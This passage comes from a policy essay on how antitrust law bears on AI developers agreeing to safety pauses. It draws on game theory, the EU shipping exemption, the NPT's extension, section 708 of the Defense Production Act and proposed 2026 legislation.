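*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) works out which agreements between two players can survive this temptation. The punishment has to hurt the cheat without hurting the victim. For example, A and B could agree that if A cheats, A holds back for one round while B presses on, and then both hold back again. B earns 8 in that round instead of 6, so it doesn't want to forgive. A earns only 1, but accepts this to get back to 6. The arrangement works if *d*, the measure of patience used earlier,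 is at least 0.6. The threat of endless retaliation works with *d* as low as 0.5, but only if B will never forgive.

In a safety race, B's reward is a round of racing alone, which leaves outsiders 6 worse off, whereas in a price war it would at least give customers a round of low prices from one seller. An outside body that holds deposits can punish A without letting B race. But the members must not be able to waive the penalty, or A could offer B part of the deposit in return for its consent.

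Firms that set prices for identical products have more trouble punishing each other in this way. Whatever profitable price B charges, A can charge slightly less and take the sales, so no fixed price both rewards B and punishes A. Farrell and Maskin found that patient firms can solve this by choosing some punishment prices at random. Even then, they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. If they choose quantities instead of prices, slightly more than a ninth is enough. *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) later corrected a mistake in one of the proofs by making the conditions slightly stricter.

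In 1997 the economist Barbara McCutcheon concluded that if chances to renegotiate undermine a cartel, an antitrust law that makes meetings risky may strengthen it. The firms may accept the risk once to set up the cartel, but not a second time to forgive a member that cheated.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, and A and B agree to punish cheating by both pressing on for two rounds. A firm that cheats gains 2 and then loses about 3.4, so the punishment deters cheating if the firms carry it out. Calling off the punishment would be worth 3.8 to each firm, while setting up the cartel is worth 20. If each meeting carries an expected fine of 5 per firm, the firms will meet to form the cartel but not to call off the punishment. They would meet for both if the expected fine were 3, and wouldn't form the cartel at all if it were more than 20.

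McCutcheon thought the cost of meeting had to be substantial to have this effect. Andersson and Wengström (2011), in *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games*, found that a cost of any size has this effect if the firms are patient enough. In an earlier experiment, Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion?*, made pairs of sellers pay to send each other messages. The sellers sent fewer messages, but they charged higher prices and kept their agreements more reliably. However, the results did not support McCutcheon's explanation.

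In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, however, collusion became more common when pairs of sellers could chat again between the two periods. In theory, this should have ended collusion, because after any cheating both sellers would prefer the outcome worth 120 to the one worth 30. The sellers did punish each other less, but those who had lost out eagerly scolded the cheats, which seems to have worked as a punishment at little loss to themselves. Scolding may not deter an AI delegate that negotiates for a company.

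Developers in a race-ending agreement would face the same temptation to forgive breaches, and if they did, outsiders would bear much of the danger. The experiments don't show whether regular meetings would make members more lenient or more ashamed. It seems safest to let review meetings change future terms but not excuse past breaches.

### The shipping exemption that lapsed

In 1995 the European Union began exempting liner shipping consortia from its ban on restrictive agreements. Members of a consortium run joint container services, often by pooling ships. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *European Commission removes safe harbour for shipping liners* (2023), the original reasoning was that consortia would use space on ships better and pass a fair share of the savings on to customers. The exemption applied to consortia with a combined market share below 30% (*European Commission decides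 not to extend antitrust block exemption for liner shipping*, 2023).

The European Commission replaced the rules in 2009 and extended them in 2014 and 2020, but let them expire on 25 April 2024. Its *Expiry of Commission Regulation (EC) No 906/2009* (2023) explains why. Few consortia qualified for the exemption in 2020, and each included a top-five carrier that also belonged to a non-exempt consortium on the same route. The exemption was therefore no longer helping small carriers compete with large ones. No carrier named it as a factor in deciding whether to join a consortium.

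The carriers also failed to prove that customers benefited. They couldn't show what would have happened without consortia, and freight rates were too volatile for simple comparisons. Carriers had made record profits while demand exceeded capacity. Customers accepted that consortia had helped reduce costs and transit times, but warned that entering the market had become prohibitively expensive. Most groups other than the carriers wanted closer supervision.

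The exemption lasted 29 years, so its expiry dates were slow to end it. When it ended, the consortia came under the ordinary competition rules rather than being outlawed. The Commission probably found it easier to refuse an extension because refusing had such limited consequences.

A successful race-ending agreement could easily fail the same test, because its members can't prove that it prevented an accident. If a regulator ends every pact whose benefits are unproven, it may end good ones too. It could instead ask for evidence members can produce, such as the safety work they did in the extra time, the tests their models failed and the faults they repaired before release.

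### The treaty that became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent, but Italy, Germany, Sweden and others wanted to be able to reconsider if many more countries acquired nuclear weapons, according to ACRONYM Reports' *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995).

Under the treaty, members had to meet after 25 years and decide, by majority, whether it would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This was not a true sunset clause, because they did not have the option of ending the treaty immediately.

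The approaching decision still gave other countries some leverage. In April 1995, days before the conference opened, Britain promised to withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Britain and France also stopped asking for an exception to the planned ban on nuclear tests. Arab states withheld their support because they wanted the conference to address Israel's nuclear weapons, and they obtained a separate resolution on the Middle East.

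The members made the treaty permanent on 11 May without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted stronger reviews every five years and a set of disarmament goals, including a test-ban treaty by 1996. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability" (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*).

The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that several delegates objected to extending the treaty indefinitely. Malaysia's delegate called indefinite extension "a carte blanche" for the nuclear powers. He preferred renewable 25-year periods and thought a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria's delegate said permanence would remove the urgency from disarmament talks. Du Preez, a former South African delegate, also doubts that indefinite extension was sure to win a vote. Canada claimed signatures from 103 of the 175 delegations,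 but two advocacy groups counted only 63 to 73 in favour of unconditional extension.

The reviews have been a poor substitute for an expiry date. The 2000 and 2010 reviews produced agreed steps towards disarmament, but the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). It is hard to say whether renewable periods would have done better. The last three conferences broke down over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, and the same disputes could have endangered the treaty itself if it had come up for renewal in 2020.

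### Who could afford to refuse?

| | Shipping exemption | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What had a time limit | Permission to cooperate | The agreement itself |
| Who decided | A public body outside the consortia | A majority of the members |
| Who had to justify renewal | The carriers | Nobody, since the treaty would continue in some form |
| What outsiders could do | Give evidence | Observe and lobby |
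| Cost of refusal to those deciding | Low | Possibly more nuclear-armed neighbours |

Offshore Energy's *European Commission ends shipping consortia antitrust exemption* reports that the Commission heard from carriers, their customers, freight forwarders, ports and terminal operators. Non-members and campaigners had less influence on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Eight non-member states and 91 non-governmental organisations attended at least one preparatory meeting. In InDepthNews' *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference in Retrospect*, a campaigner recalls lobbying non-nuclear states to reject indefinite extension, but campaigners had no vote.

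The countries that wanted disarmament had votes, but they needed the treaty for their own security. ACRONYM Reports describes the threat to topple the treaty as something they wanted but also feared. B faces the same problem after A has cheated, because a threat that would hurt the side making it is hard to believe.

A regulator could be in the same position with an AI pact if refusing renewal would restart a dangerous race. A law that required danger tests whether or not the pact continued would make refusal less risky. The regulator could then end an agreement that had begun to protect profits, and the tests would continue.

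### Bargaining over renewal

Each renewal date also lets members punish price cuts by ending the pact, as in the earlier example of linked agreements. Suppose a pact among six developers is worth 8 a period to each, and renewal must be unanimous. One developer could refuse to sign until the others raised their prices, and each of them would rather agree than lose the pact if agreeing cost it less than 8 a period. If renewal needed only four votes, a single developer could not block it.

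But majority voting doesn't stop members from selling their votes. Many countries without nuclear facilities had little direct interest in the 1995 decision, and ACRONYM Reports found they were happy to promise support in return for aid and trade favours. Similarly, a developer that didn't much care about a safety rule could trade its vote for cheap computing power or a promise that a rival would stay out of its market.

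Longer terms give members fewer of these opportunities, but also let a bad rule last longer. American defence law puts a five-year limit on some agreements between companies, which would be a long time in AI. A pact could instead bind its members for several years but let a public body end it after any annual review. Outsiders could then ask for the pact to end early, but members couldn't use the reviews to threaten each other.

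## Has any law combined these safeguards, and did it work?

Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act combines most of these safeguards, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Its main recent use was to get medical supplies made and distributed during a pandemic, whereas AI companies in a pact would use it to hold products back.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" under government supervision and gives those who follow the rules a defence against antitrust suits. The FTC gives the example of companies that agree to provide ships to the Defense Department in a military emergency.

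### What section 708 requires

Companies can't start the process. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. If the president delegates this authority, the official normally needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting companies.

A government official then chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, and the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman, or their delegates, take part. The government announces each meeting in the Federal Register, its official journal, at least seven days ahead. Anyone may send written comments, and may attend unless the official closes the meeting for a reason such as secrecy. The official sends a full transcript to both antitrust authorities.

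The agreement takes effect only after the official in charge certifies that it is necessary and the Attorney General finds in writing that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. This test resembles Justice Blackmun's approach in the engineers' case, and officials can apply it without putting a number on the danger. But nobody has to show that outsiders gain more than they lose. A pause that averted harm of 5 and imposed losses of 25 on outsiders could pass if nothing milder would avert the same harm.

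Once the agreement is running, a federal employee must attend every meeting, and members must keep records and open them to the authorities. Members must be "reasonably representative" of their industry, which would make it harder for the leading AI developers to leave out smaller ones. The Attorney General or the official in charge can change or end the agreement at any time, and antitrust protection for later conduct then stops immediately. The agreement expires after five years (two years until 2009) unless officials repeat both findings.

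A company that is sued has to prove that its conduct was within the agreement's scope and that the government actively supervised the agreement. AI developers with an approved agreement on danger tests would therefore have no defence for fixing subscription prices. The defence also fails if the party suing shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". Until 1991 the defence required good faith, so the party suing now has more to prove. This change probably matters less than the scope rule, because a company's motives are a poor guide to the harm it does.

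Outsiders can comment, attend open meetings and read the transcripts, but they have no vote. If officials withhold records, outsiders can sue in the federal court in Washington, where the officials must justify withholding them. But the law allows officials to withhold classified material and trade secrets, which might cover most of what AI developers would discuss. Section 708 also has no rule about what members may learn from each other. A federal chair can stop a conversation about prices, but developers who discuss a paused model will probably learn more about each other's launch dates.

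Section 708 remains in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions exempt from the Act's sunset clause. Under a stopgap measure printed in the Congressional Record (2026), most of the Act's other powers will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the measure became law in early September. A House committee voted 41–0 in April to extend the rest of the Act to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but the bill had no Senate companion by August.

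### The pandemic agreement

On 12 May 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) announced a public meeting about an agreement to make and distribute healthcare supplies. It held the meeting nine days later and received 34 written comments. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) appeared on 17 August, 97 days after the announcement.

Members still couldn't coordinate until FEMA activated a more detailed "plan of action", and each plan needed its own finding from the Attorney General. FEMA (2020) announced a plan for protective equipment in December. In May 2021 FEMA activated four plans, including one for test kits.

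FEMA chose which companies to invite, approved every meeting in advance and alone decided which activities the pandemic made necessary. Only officials could expel a member, which partly addresses the earlier worry that members could use a safety pact to enforce prices. Rivals couldn't expel a company for undercutting them, but they could all leave with 15 days' notice.

The meetings were less open than the law's general rule suggests. FEMA's *Meeting To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708* (2021) opened only part of a May meeting to the public. That September, FEMA's *Meetings To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708* (2021) announced two meetings that had already happened. Section 708 allows late notice of closed meetings, but such notice prevents outsiders from objecting before the meetings take place.

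It is hard to say whether the agreement worked. FEMA's notices describe who could meet and under what rules, but they don't show whether the agreement got hospitals more masks or lower prices, or whether the supervision prevented any collusion. *Defense Production Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA was the only agency to have set up a new voluntary agreement since 2018, so there is little other recent experience to learn from. FEMA said the agreement was due to expire in August 2025 unless the Attorney General approved its renewal.

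### Using it for an AI pause

The text probably allows a president who thinks that a race to build AI threatens the country to invite developers to agree on a pause. In 2009 Congress removed wording that tied agreements under the law to expanding production beyond civilian needs, and now requires only that they "help provide for the national defense". But the section's title still refers to expanding production and supply, which opponents would surely point out in court.

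Speed is a bigger problem. Almost seven months passed between FEMA's first announcement and its plan for protective equipment. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would more than triple in seven months.

The government could avoid much of the delay by approving an agreement before anyone needs it. FEMA's agreement covered any pandemic, not just COVID-19, and went unused until the agency activated a plan. Officials could likewise approve a pause in advance and activate it when a model fails a danger test. They would still have to define the test well enough for the Attorney General to judge whether a milder measure would be enough.

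Even then, the defence covers only federal antitrust law and similar state laws, so the European Commission could still investigate a pause that affected European customers. The process also depends on a president who wants it, and the current administration has ridiculed the companies' request for an exemption.

### Why the other American routes fit badly

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act encourages competitors to do research together. Courts judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses, not triple damages. This could help developers who test models together, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, so it wouldn't cover a pause. Its notification process also suits formal ventures better than a researcher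 who wants to warn a counterpart at another company quickly.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a closer model for quick warnings. Under the Act, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other counter them, for cybersecurity purposes. The Justice Department and the FTC had already said in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct such sharing. But according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, companies remained uncertain enough that Congress legislated 20 months later.

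The 2015 law covers traditional cybersecurity rather than the wider dangers of AI. Its protections expire on 11 December, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Congress keeps moving the expiry date by a few months, which gives companies little certainty and doesn't require anyone to assess whether the law works.

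Business review letters often take months, and they don't prevent private plaintiffs from suing. New guidelines on collaboration would be quicker to use once issued, but the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security examined the question after July 2026.

Developers' response to distillation suggests that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs. American companies say Chinese developers have done this on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, testified that antitrust concerns made its members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

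This is evidence that lawyers' caution prevents some cooperation, but it doesn't show that all of that cooperation would be harmless. The Chinese developers are also competitors, and their models can give the American companies' customers a cheap alternative. A joint effort to stop them could protect the members' prices as well as national security.

### The 2026 proposals

Felstead suggests amending the research act to allow limits on output after a specific safety trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. The limits would have to be linked to reducing the risk, and the process would be "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable". He also proposes an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the 2015 law, and new guidelines with explicit safe harbours for safety research. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was among several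 groups that asked the agencies for guidance.

On 23 July, two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a more detailed proposal in Congress, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, help each other or jointly delay a model to address listed risks. These risks include biological and cyber weapons, theft by hostile states and a loss of human control over AI.

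Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing those risks. They would need internal controls on how they used what they learned, and would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law, and a court could also stop a well-meant delay that was likely to increase the danger.

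According to a Just Security article, these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but its writers had developed their own proposal on the subject and their institute advised the bill's sponsors. The safeguards they list don't include a public text, an official at meetings, a seat for outsiders or an expiry date for each agreement. The bill therefore relies much more on motive than section 708 does. An exclusive purpose may also be nearly impossible to prove. Amodei's September essay presented preserving "commercial advantage" as a benefit of coordination, which a plaintiff's lawyer would cite as evidence of a second purpose.

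Amodei's waiver for safety conversations would have dropped another safeguard, because he said the government did not need to take part. Instead of an exemption, Hanley and Rao proposed rules for structuring the talks.

| Route | Could it cover a joint pause? | Protection from customers' lawsuits | Main official check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 | Probably, if the president starts it | A defence for members who kept to its terms | Findings in advance, officials at meetings |
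| Research act | No | Lower damages | Notification |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | No | Yes, for sharing and assistance | Limited to cybersecurity purposes |
| Business review letter | Only if the department is content | None | Review in advance |
| Felstead's amended research act | Yes, after a safety trigger | Lower damages | Time limit and review |
| July 2026 bill | Yes | A defence for companies that prove their purpose | Notice to the Justice Department |
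| Amodei's waiver | Only talks about one | Probably none without a statute | Approval of the waiver |

Section 708 has the strongest checks in the table, but those checks make it slow. The July bill would let researchers act within days. Accepting weaker checks for that speed seems reasonable for warnings about a dangerous flaw, which take nothing away from customers. A joint delay does take something away from them, so for delays the bill could require, as section 708 does, a published finding that no milder measure would work.

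### How commitment raises the legal risk

Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme shows why developers want protection. When a developer's model fails a danger test, that developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes after the first developer has investigated and reduced the danger.

These steps could be the same in every version of the scheme, but the legal risk rises as developers bind themselves more firmly. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but there may also be no pause. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped.

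In a firmer version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output. If each developer signed because it knew its rivals were signing the same terms, a court might infer an agreement among them, as the Supreme Court did with the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*.

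A formal pausing agreement carries the most legal risk, because a court could treat it as illegal per se. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties, also prove that an agreement exists. Developers therefore face less legal risk if they promise to pause without these features, but then others have no reason to believe them.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI with broadly human-level abilities before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing might count as a decision by OpenAI alone rather than an agreement, but assistance would presumably need the other developer's consent. He also notes that the charter doesn't define the conditions clearly enough for anyone to tell when the promise applies.

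### Letting the state set the limit

A government could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself, for example by ordering developers to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon, and Amodei's November proposal also relies on a statute. A mandate would bind even developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

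Governments can also act much faster than section 708 allows. In the summer of 2026, the American government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models for 18 days because of their capabilities, without needing any agreement among rivals. But an order against one company's models does not limit a race, and it may even help that company's competitors.

Critics reply that leading firms can shape a mandate to shut out new ones. The legal protection for joint lobbying makes this easier. A needless pause would hurt customers just as much if Congress ordered it, and they couldn't claim treble damages. A mandate therefore solves the companies' antitrust problem without removing the danger that worried antitrust lawyers.

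Congress could help reduce that danger by borrowing safeguards from Section 708. It could require the agency that sets the limit to publish a finding that no less anticompetitive rule would work and to release transcripts of its meetings with developers. It could also make the limit lapse unless the agency justified it again. The law would need a quick procedure for emergencies, or these duties would cost the mandate its advantage in speed.

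The other objection is that no single state can bind the rest. Meserole testified that foreign developers were only four to six months behind American ones, so a six-month American pause could use up the entire lead. The loss may be smaller if Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation, because they would have less to copy while American companies released nothing new. But they would probably keep advancing, and Anthropic says that a meaningful pause needs developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

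Several governments could agree on a common limit and each impose it at home. Companies would not need an antitrust exemption, because they would only be obeying their own country's law. But people in countries outside the agreement would have no right to comment on its terms or read a transcript of the talks unless the governments gave them that right.
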